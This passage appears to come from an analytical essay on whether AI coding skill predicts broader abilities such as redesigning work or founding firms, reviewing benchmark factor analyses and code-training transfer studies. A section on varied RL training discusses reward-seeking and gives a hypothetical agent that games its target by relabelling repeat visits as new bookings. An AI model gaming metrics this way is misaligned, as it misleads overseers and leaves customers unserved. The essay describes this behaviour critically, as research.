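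The first component's 60% share of the variance does not show how well coding predicts founding, even though it sounds like evidence for a general ability. Bug fixing and founding correlate at only 0.2, so bug-fixing scores predict 4% of the variance in founding scores. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.4 instead, the first component would still capture 60% of the variance, but bug-fixing scores would predict 16% of the variance in founding scores.

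The usual rules for counting factors could also miss the difference. The Kaiser criterion keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1. The second component, which accounts for most of the variance in founding, has an eigenvalue of 0.9, so a researcher using this rule would report a single factor. Parallel analysis, a stricter method, keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the matching component in randomly shuffled scores. It would probably discard the second component too, because shuffled scores on three tests usually give a second eigenvalue of about 1.

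### How much one factor explains

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. All ten loadings were above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark. No benchmark is separate from the others in the way that founding is in the invented example.

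Other researchers have used different tests and models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used only five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and difficult science questions. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measured creativity in areas such as brainstorming, storytelling and humour. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the group's own collection of benchmark results.

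| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 67 datasets, averaged into six areas | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Beaty and colleagues averaged many datasets within each area before looking for a factor. Averaging cancels some of the error in individual tests, which makes the areas correlate more strongly. Epoch AI's collection is more varied, with tests of video understanding and of operating a computer, which probably lowers its percentage. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain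 a substantial but unknown amount of measurement noise, which can make two abilities look less related than they are.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the results of 65 models on 163 tasks. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using the shared structure in the results and a new model's answers to 16 questions, they predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Their best method allowed for several abilities and predicted better than a version with only one.

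But the tasks were new only to the model whose scores the researchers were predicting. Another 55 models had already attempted them, so the researchers knew how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on. Nobody has comparable records of models trying to found repair firms, so 16 exam questions could not support a similar forecast for business creation.

### Where coding fits

Krakauer found that every pair of tests he could compare was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82 across eight tests. Outside those eight, scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. He suggests that the two skills are nearly independent.

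The evidence for this is weak. Krakauer included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, and only nine models had scores on all six tests in the comparison. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7. In a broader comparison, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between models' rankings on two tests was 0.79 when the tests were in the same category and 0.68 when they were in different ones. Coding therefore seems to fit the general pattern of correlation across categories, though rankings correlate somewhat more strongly between tests of similar skills.

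Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how far a single number can describe a model. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 would score 50%, and one with a capability of 2.5 would score about 82%. Fitting C_m, D_b and α_b to all the known scores makes it possible to compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

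Ho and colleagues describe each model with one number for simplicity, and accept that it cannot describe a model fully. Their formula still explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons on METR's tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, predicted those time horizons worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software. But the comparison rests on few models, and an average over many tests contains less noise than any one of them, so the result doesn't show that long software projects depend on something other than coding.

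Some of the formula's clearest errors also involve coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

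Epoch AI found a similar difference when it analysed what remains after the first component. Models that score high on the second component are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The tests with a large weight on it include The Agent Company, in which agents do office jobs at a simulated software firm, and a test based on Factorio, a video game about building and improving factories.

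These are probably the closest tests in the collection to workflow redesign. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, has one of the larger weights on the first component but not on the second. So skill at office work may vary partly independently of skill at repairing code. But the second component was only borderline statistically significant, and adding a few more models could change the result.

### What could produce a shared factor

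Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor that summarizes test scores and a general ability that causes them. Psychologists have argued about this distinction for over a century, because overlapping skills, or skills that help each other develop, can also produce a general factor.

In AI, a large general factor could arise simply because richer companies buy more training material of every kind. Suppose training on one skill does nothing for the others, and a model's score on each test is its developer's budget plus some luck specific to that skill. If budgets have a variance of 4 and luck has a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. With three tests, the first principal component then captures (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87% of the variance.

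Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, which makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, they have to improve each ability separately, and they work on many of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics by late 2025. It considers the companies' investment in specialised training material stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

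Release dates also inflate the correlations. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, so even tests of unrelated skills will correlate when old and new models are compared together. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each test, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so that improvement accounts for only part of the pattern. But models released in the same month can still have very different training budgets, so spending could explain some of what remains.

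Differences in model size also account for some of the correlation between test scores. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he removed the effect of size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size predicted nearly half of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor mostly stands in for size.

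Kearns then tried a statistical model in which a system's size influences several abilities and scores level off near the top and bottom of each test. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But another of his models, which included the levelling off but not size, produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Allowing for the levelling off, rather than including size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

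His preferred model also predicted scores on held-out tasks slightly better than an existing method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Model size explains part of the agreement between tests. The number of abilities inferred from the rest depends partly on the method of analysis. The sample is also less informative than the number of models suggests, because most models on the leaderboard he used are adaptations of a few originals, as Krumdick and colleagues point out.

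Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variance on his five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the earlier peak to companies all using larger models and more data, and the decline to differences in design, more specialised training on code and greater use of tools. Each of these periods has only seven models, so the decline may not be real. A further fall to 64% is based on four models and four tests, and no statistical test confirmed a second factor in any period.

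He also reports signs of a trade-off, because most of the correlations that remained after he removed the first component were negative, with an average of −0.24. The average would be about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another, because the first component gives the five tests almost equal weights, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. It may still be meaningful that coding went with school arithmetic, and competition mathematics with difficult science.

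If the general factor is weakening, coding scores will predict other abilities less well, even if models keep improving at all of them.

### The model and the software around it

Test scores can also reflect an agent's scaffold. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, combined three models with two scaffolds and ran them more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model, 1.5% to the scaffold, and 30.1% to the breadth of the task and the area of science.

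This suggests that, on these tasks, choosing a better model matters more than choosing between two ordinary scaffolds. It doesn't show that tools are unimportant, because both scaffolds gave the models access to them. The share of variance that models and scaffolds each explain also depends on which ones the researchers tested. They tested models of very different strength, including GPT-4o from 2024, but the scaffolds worked in similar ways. A scaffold that kept good records over several months might make more difference to an agent running the repair firm.

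The 41.4% refers to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated separately for each model in each area of science, so a model could have high estimates in some areas and low ones in others. The result attributes much of an agent's success to the model, but it doesn't show that a single ability is responsible.

The same experiment illustrates how all models can share a weakness. Agents often succeeded when they had to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, but did worse when they had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown substance. They ignored evidence they had collected in 68% of the analysed runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Stronger models retrieved more relevant knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but structured their reasoning in much the same way as weaker ones.

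A factor analysis of final scores would not reveal such a common weakness, but the weakness could matter a great deal for workflow redesign. If an agent blamed second visits on careless technicians and ignored records showing that the parts were out of stock, it would reorganise the wrong part of the firm. The models in this experiment are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may handle evidence better.

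### Tests that are missing

None of the tests named in these studies involves redesigning a real organisation's work or founding a firm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks, and that their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Simulated businesses would fill part of the gap, but a high score in a simulation would not show that a system can build a firm that survives.

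Adding a test of founding a firm might barely change the share of variance that the first principal component explains. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.72. The first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.72)/10, or about 75%, of the variance. If the founding test is then added and correlates with none of the others, the first component still explains 68%. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that one ability explained most of the results, including those on founding.

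Haznitrama and colleagues found a milder version of this with tests borrowed from neuropsychology. Across ten models, overall scores on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on a version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the model completes a pattern of images, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. The sample is small, but the result shows why researchers should test models directly on an unfamiliar kind of task.

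Two sets of tests can also have different dominant factors. Beaty and colleagues found that their creativity factor was related to general knowledge and reasoning but distinct from them. They also found that telling a model to be creative improved its results much more than switching on its reasoning mode. Thinking of a service customers might want is a creative task, so a model's coding scores could be a poor guide to its business ideas even if its creative skills were closely related to each other.

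### General ability in people

Psychologists find a general factor in people too. According to Krakauer, it typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in a set of mental tests. Psychologists have also compared test scores with performance at work, which gives the human factor a practical meaning that the factor in AI models still lacks.

General mental ability predicts job performance less well than psychologists once thought. An influential earlier estimate put the correlation at 0.51, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers only see how the people they hire perform. The revision lowers the share of variance in performance that ability predicts from about 26% to about 10%. Structured interviews, in which every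 applicant answers the same questions, had a higher correlation with performance, at 0.42.

General ability also seems to help entrepreneurs. Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis (2010), in *If You Are So Smart, Why Aren't You an Entrepreneur?*, found that general ability raised entrepreneurs' incomes more than employees'. Having balanced abilities also raised incomes, but only for entrepreneurs.

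The economist Edward Lazear had predicted that balance would matter. In *Entrepreneurship* (2005), he compares a specialist, who can earn a living from one outstanding skill, with a founder, who needs some competence in everything the firm does. For a person with skills x₁ and x₂, the simplest version is

specialist's income = max(x₁, x₂)

founder's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

where λ is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. A brilliant programmer who cannot deal with customers would do well as an employee but badly as a founder. Among graduates of Stanford's business school, Lazear found that those who had taken more varied courses and held more varied jobs were more likely to start firms.

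If founding a firm with AI works in a similar way, a model's weakest relevant skill could matter more than its average skill or its coding score. An AI agent could make up for a weakness by delegating work to another model or a person, as a founder can by hiring someone, but it would still have to recognise that it needed help and judge whether the help was good.

Findings about people may not apply to models. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a particular test, and can improve one skill far more than the rest. Models' abilities are also structured differently. Beaty and colleagues found that creative ability was more general in models than in people on the five tasks they compared, although the best person still outperformed the best model. In the tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, people struggled to remember information from earlier steps, while models often struggled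 to use information still in their input. Only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same parts of the tests as people did.

An employer can usually assume that a new hire with a high test score will remember last week's complaints and notice when a customer is getting angry, but would have to check whether an AI model with a high score does the same.

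## Whether training on code improves other abilities

Companies train each model on many kinds of task at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one model's reinforcement learning used 147 environments, including 48 for software and information technology, 21 for financial services and 8 for professional services. The mix also changed during training, because the model was trained less in environments where it had stopped improving. If this model turned out to be good at scheduling repair visits, its scores would not show whether the software tasks had helped. Researchers therefore compare copies of one model trained on different material.

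### Measuring transfer

Training transfer from task A to task B is the change in a model's score on B after training on A. A gain of four points is hard to interpret alone. It is impressive if nothing else raises the score, and small if a little direct practice adds thirty points. The transfer ratio makes the comparison explicit:

transfer ratio = (change in score on B after training on A) / (change in score on B after the same amount of training on B)

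A ratio of 1 means training on A improves performance on B as much as training on B itself, and a ratio of 0 means it doesn't help. A negative ratio means training on A makes the model worse at B, which researchers call negative transfer.

Suppose one copy of a model practises fixing bugs, and other copies spend the same amount of training on scheduling repairs or answering complaints. All the numbers here are invented:

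| Test | Score before | After training on bug fixing | After training on the tested task | Transfer ratio from bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling repairs | 30 | 34 | 50 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Answering complaints | 50 | 47 | 62 | −3/12 = −0.25 |

Training the model to fix bugs improves its scheduling a fifth as much as training it on scheduling would. It also makes the model slightly worse at answering complaints, perhaps because its replies have become short and technical.

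The ratio can mislead in two ways. First, almost any further training might help a little, for example by teaching the model to follow instructions more closely. If a copy trained on chemistry questions also reached 33 at scheduling, only one of the four points would be due to anything special about code. Second, the ratio can be high because direct training works badly. If practice at scheduling added only two points because the firm's feedback was slow and ambiguous, the ratio would be 2, even though training on code had helped no more than before. This could easily happen with workflow redesign and business creation, so researchers should report both score changes as well as the ratio.

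Negative transfer has two common causes. When the total amount of training is fixed, adding code means training less on other data. Training on code after other training can also overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. A company could fix the first problem by paying for more training, but that wouldn't necessarily fix the second.

### Code in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models to find out what code contributes at this stage. The models were very small by current standards, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

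In one comparison, researchers trained one model on 400 billion tokens of text with almost no code, and another on 200 billion tokens of code followed by 200 billion tokens that were mostly text. The code-first model scored 8.8% higher in relative terms (like a rise from 50 to 54.4 points) on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions and completing sentences. But it scored about 14% lower than the text-only model on factual questions. This follows from the results of a third model, which started with an equal mixture of code and text and beat the text-only model by 4.1% and the code-first model by 21% on those questions.

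The researchers also trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code:

| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language, compared with no code | Factual knowledge, compared with no code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% better | 3.4% worse |
| 75% | About as good as at 25% | 31% worse |
| 100% | 18.3% worse | 86% worse |

Coding scores rose linearly as the share of code grew, while reasoning improved only until code made up a quarter of the training data. This matters for forecasts because companies already train on a lot of code. Aryabumi and colleagues report that it made up 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3. Their results suggest that adding more code to such a mixture could make a model much better at programming without improving its reasoning.

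The last stage of pretraining, when developers often use a smaller amount of high-quality material, provides a cleaner comparison. Two copies of a model received the same number of tokens at this stage. The copy whose material was 20% code improved by 3.6% at reasoning, while the copy without code did not improve. Code was the planned difference between them, so this is good evidence of some transfer to short reasoning tests.

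It is less clear which property of code helps. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) separate pure code, meaning programs without comments or explanations, from material that mixes code with ordinary language, such as worked problems in finance or science. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens and trained models from scratch with and without the pure code, keeping the mixed material in both cases. The total number of tokens was the same, so the models without pure code were trained on more of everything else.

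The version with pure code was much better at programming, but its average score in mathematics was 14.38% lower. The loss was larger on harder tests. Its score rose by 0.4% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but fell by 22.64% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and by 47.16% on OlympiadBench, which is harder still. It also scored just over 2% lower on two tests of everyday common sense.

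The model trained without pure code may have been better at mathematics because its training data included more mathematics, so these losses do not show that training on code damages mathematical ability. When the researchers removed the pure code, they replaced it partly with more mathematics. If pure code had made up 20% of the tokens, for example, removing it would have increased every other kind of material by a quarter. The experiment does show that pure code is a poor way to improve mathematical ability when the total amount of training data is fixed. A company that added code without removing anything might see no loss.

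Transfer from mathematics to programming was stronger. Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, by 37.11%, even though it displaced other material. But it lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, a test of working out what a short program does. Training on pure code had no equivalent benefit for mathematics, so evidence that training on one subject helps with another doesn't show that the reverse is true.

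Zhao and colleagues think earlier researchers credited code with benefits that came from mixed material. Some results from Aryabumi and colleagues support this view. Replacing 15% of the code in a model's training data with discussions of programming, reports of software problems and notebooks that combine code with explanation improved reasoning by 6.3% but made coding 9.4% worse. Replacing some code with web-page markup and similar formats also improved reasoning and hurt coding. The reasoning gains cannot have come from better programming, because programming got worse both times.

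Results from a small amount of synthetic code complicate this explanation. When verified Python problems replaced 10% of the ordinary code, reasoning improved by 9% and coding by 44.9%. But these problems may also have mixed language and code, since the lead author told VentureBeat that the researchers created the programs from written problem statements. Comparing training with and without those statements would help show whether the statements or the programs improved reasoning.

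Zhao and colleagues also looked for mathematical writing structured like code. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text, used it to find the most code-like passages in their mathematics collection, and replaced an equal amount of ordinary mathematics with them. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, while programming scores fell by about 1%. Results on easy problems got worse, including a 6.29% drop on GSM8K.

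They conclude that visible steps, such as subgoals, separate cases and checks, teach reasoning better than executable code does. This is plausible, but the selected passages were also about five times as long as the comparison passages and had more steps in their derivations, so the extra detail might have helped regardless of structure. Still, the experiment shows that training on text that resembles code can make a model considerably better at reasoning without making it a better programmer.

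Training on code can also help a model with tasks that use a similar format. To use a tool, a model usually has to write a request with brackets, quotation marks and labelled values in the right places. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on small language models, notes that these symbols are common in code and rare in prose. A model trained mostly on code can write such requests easily because its training included billions of examples with correctly paired brackets. An agent at the repair firm would benefit from this whenever it updated the booking system. In a test, it would appear better at office work, but its familiarity with the format would not help it decide which bookings to change.

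None of these pretraining experiments tests a model on a long task with changing circumstances. Aryabumi and colleagues could not afford to train very large models, but VentureBeat quotes them as expecting the same pattern at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of several sizes and designs. Neither result shows how training on code affects a model that already reasons well and can act as an agent.

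### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Much of the skill of today's coding agents comes from training after this first stage. In *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) used records of software changes to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with reinforcement learning. The model read a description of a problem and the relevant code, then proposed a change. It received a reward based on how closely its proposal matched the change programmers had made. After this training, it solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

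The model also improved on five kinds of task that it had not practised: writing short functions, using software libraries, predicting what programs do, mathematics and general language understanding. A second copy, trained to imitate written solutions to the same kind of software problems, got worse on average across these tasks. The difference suggests that the method of training can matter as much as its subject. But three of the five tasks concern programs, the other two consist of short questions with known answers, and none resembles reorganising the repair firm.

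Huan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning-tuned models. Most that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while imitation often caused the model to forget general skills.

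The likely reason is that imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own attempts, while imitation pushes it towards solutions that someone else wrote, including their style and vocabulary. Huan and colleagues found that imitation caused much larger changes in the model's internal activity and choice of words. A company that wants its coding agent to remain good at dealing with customers therefore has a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, though this finding does not show that coding practice would make the agent better with customers.

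Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared more subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading, and used them to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training on other subjects improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and table reading improved substantially only with direct training on those subjects.

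The researchers attribute this to pretraining data, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. On this view, reinforcement learning in one subject helps a model use knowledge it already has in another, so it helps little where the model has little of that knowledge. Pretraining data includes many books and articles about business but, as Reed argued, few records of the work itself, so training on code might improve what a model writes about pricing without improving the prices it sets.

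Cheng and colleagues also trained two models on all six subjects together, and these beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% on 17 tests. A company that only wants a capable model may therefore prefer to mix subjects and not worry about transfer, but its results will be less useful for testing whether one ability underlies all the subjects.

### Agents that practise office work

The tests in these experiments take a model only minutes, but agents that do office work need longer training tasks, which developers have started to build. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes some agents that practise fixing software and others that practise everyday tasks, such as placing an order, moving money between accounts or updating a customer's record. Training on the everyday tasks raised success from about 48% to 55%, as the agent learned to explore each application before acting.

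That gain came from practising the kind of task the researchers measured, so it is the denominator of a transfer ratio. The numerator would be the improvement on tasks involving orders and customer records by an agent that had practised only fixing software. If that agent improved by two percentage points, the ratio would be about 0.3.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, tested transfer in the opposite direction. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data is widely useful. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning. The tasks included no software engineering, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

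| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many different tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The comparison used 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the gain is about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, which means it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. But the result comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

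The 5.8-point gain in software and the 17.5-point gain in office work come from different tests, so their ratio, about a third, is not the transfer ratio. Calculating the transfer ratio would require training another copy of the model on software tasks with the same effort, which the researchers did not do.

They did examine how training changed the model's behaviour. One office task was to calculate how often clicks on a home page led to visits to a shop. The original model divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%, which it flagged as strange before carrying on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a course-planning task, the original model correctly rejected a course for being at the wrong level but added it later while fixing an overloaded term, whereas the trained model kept to the rule on levels.

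Its software work changed in similar ways. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and its repairs added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Ritchie and colleagues propose that models learn four habits from long tasks: choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the larger purpose and checking the result. They argue that these habits are useful in any long task.

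An agent at the repair firm would need all four habits. For example, if it remembered that the aim was fewer second visits, it would not accept a plan that only shortened first visits. The result therefore gives some support for a shared ability to carry out long tasks. But every office task came with a goal and criteria for success, so the result doesn't show that the habits include noticing that second visits are the firm's main problem.

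The training also had two stages, which makes the cause harder to identify. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up general working habits, such as checking its work, that could explain some of the improvement in software. Scores after the first stage alone would help to separate the two effects. Imitation made models worse at other tasks in experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues, so if it helped here, the length or variety of the tasks may explain why.

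Earlier work that Ritchie and colleagues describe also suggests that the form of the training tasks matters. In a comparison of four environments, agents kept more of their ability in other areas if they had trained where there was more to observe and attempts took more steps. Realism and superficial similarity to the new task mattered less. The researchers varied only the richness of the observations, so the link with longer attempts is only a correlation. If longer attempts do help, a month-long software project might prepare an agent for business better than thousands of short programming puzzles, or even short business exercises.

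### What varied training encourages

Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that nobody set out to reward. Suppose a model is rewarded only for passing the test and makes 100 attempts at the double-booking repair. In 20 of them it begins by reproducing the error, and 15 of those succeed, compared with 40 of the other 80. If training makes each successful attempt 1.2 times as likely and each failed one about 0.76 times as likely, the share that begins by reproducing the error rises from 20% to about 21.8%, because those attempts succeed more often.

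The general rule is an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection, the Price equation. In its simplest form,

change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z)

where z measures the trait in each attempt, w is the factor by which training changes the probability of that attempt, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to become more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated learner. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common if it was correlated with the quality that earned the reward, and less common if the correlation was negative. If none of the possible actions showed the trait, it could not spread at all.

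This suggests that coding practice could strengthen habits that also help in business, such as checking assumptions, because those habits help programs pass their tests. But if an agent never asks whether a task is worth doing, it could not learn to ask through reinforcement learning alone, because there would be no such attempts to strengthen. Coding practice could even discourage the question, since an agent that stops to ask whether a bug is worth fixing may only lose time if someone has already decided to fix it.

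Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more detailed method, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in all 1,000. If they are split equally among ten environments, each such trick can be reinforced in only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

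An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar conclusion. In that model, a general strategy that was very rare at the start could still become dominant if training was varied enough. This advantage disappears if learning in one environment doesn't affect behaviour in the others. The prediction therefore assumes some transfer between environments, so it cannot prove that any exists between code and business.

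The general strategy discussed in both works is reward-seeking, an unwelcome one in which a model tries to work out what will earn a high score and does that. It would be useful in every environment with a grader. But a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could reinforce good general skills, a habit of pleasing graders, or both.

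The two are hard to tell apart with further tests, because a model that is good at pleasing graders may do well on many kinds of test. The difference would appear in a real firm, where a reward-seeking agent told to reduce second visits might record each one as a new booking. The recorded number would fall, but technicians would drive just as far and customers would still wait days for the part.

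### An experiment on code and business

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether training a model on code makes it better at redesigning an organisation's work or running a business. Such an experiment is possible, though expensive.

Researchers would start with identical copies of a capable model and give them equal amounts of further training. One group would practise software engineering, a second would practise workflow redesign and business creation through case studies and simulations, and a third would practise something unrelated, such as chemistry. The chemistry group's results would show how much any further training helps, and the business group's results would provide the denominator of the transfer ratio.

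For a fair comparison, the three kinds of practice should use equal computing, the same training method and tasks of similar length, since the results of Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long tasks teach habits that short ones do not. If the copies first imitate another model, they should all imitate the same one. Each group should also include several separately trained copies, because a single copy might do well by luck, and giving it hundreds of firms to run would only measure that copy more precisely.

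For workflow redesign, the researchers could recruit firms like the appliance repairer and assign them to the groups at random. Each agent would get the same records, access to staff and authority to make changes. After six months, someone outside the firm would use customers' own reports to count second visits, costs and complaints, so that an agent could not improve the figures by relabelling bookings. In half the firms, the agents would be unable to write and run programs. If training on software helped only in the firms where agents could do so, the benefit would come from using code as a tool.

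For business creation, each agent would receive the same small budget and the same legal help to start a firm. Survival is a crude measure, which makes this part costly. Suppose 30% of the firms in the chemistry group survive for a year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 40% in the software group. A standard formula for the number of firms needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

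With survival rates p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, it gives about 350 firms in each group, or more than 1,000 in all. Differences between copies trained the same way would raise the number.

A study of workflow redesign would need fewer firms, because researchers can measure each firm before and after the change. To detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 175 firms in each group if they measured only the results afterwards. Adjusting for each firm's earlier results would reduce this to about 90, if earlier and later results correlated at 0.7. It would therefore make sense to start with workflow redesign, in firms that already keep good records.

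If the software group improved much more than the chemistry group and nearly as much as the business group, better coding would be a cause of better redesign. If only the business group improved, developers would have to train for redesign separately. If no group improved, the transfer ratio would be undefined, and researchers would first have to find training that improves redesign.

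## Testing the same models on different kinds of work

Companies have already released dozens of models, so researchers can test the same models on several kinds of work without training their own. These tests show whether the models that program best also do best at redesigning work and running a business, and what mistakes they make outside programming, though not what made a model good at any of these tasks.

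### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

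According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks were software and research tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours. Horizons on them had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR then estimated horizons from other benchmarks. Horizons were roughly one to three hours in science questions and competition mathematics, much as in software. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

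A model could therefore complete an hour-long programming task but fail a two-minute task that involved using a computer like a person. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives an example from OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. People succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The gap soon closed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported a score of 75% on a revised version of OSWorld. The length of the programming tasks a model could complete was a poor guide to its computer use in 2025, but further development could overcome this weakness.

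The tasks in METR's November 2026 update are longer and more varied. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, they report that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Models are weaker on tasks that are hard to score, but are improving on those too.

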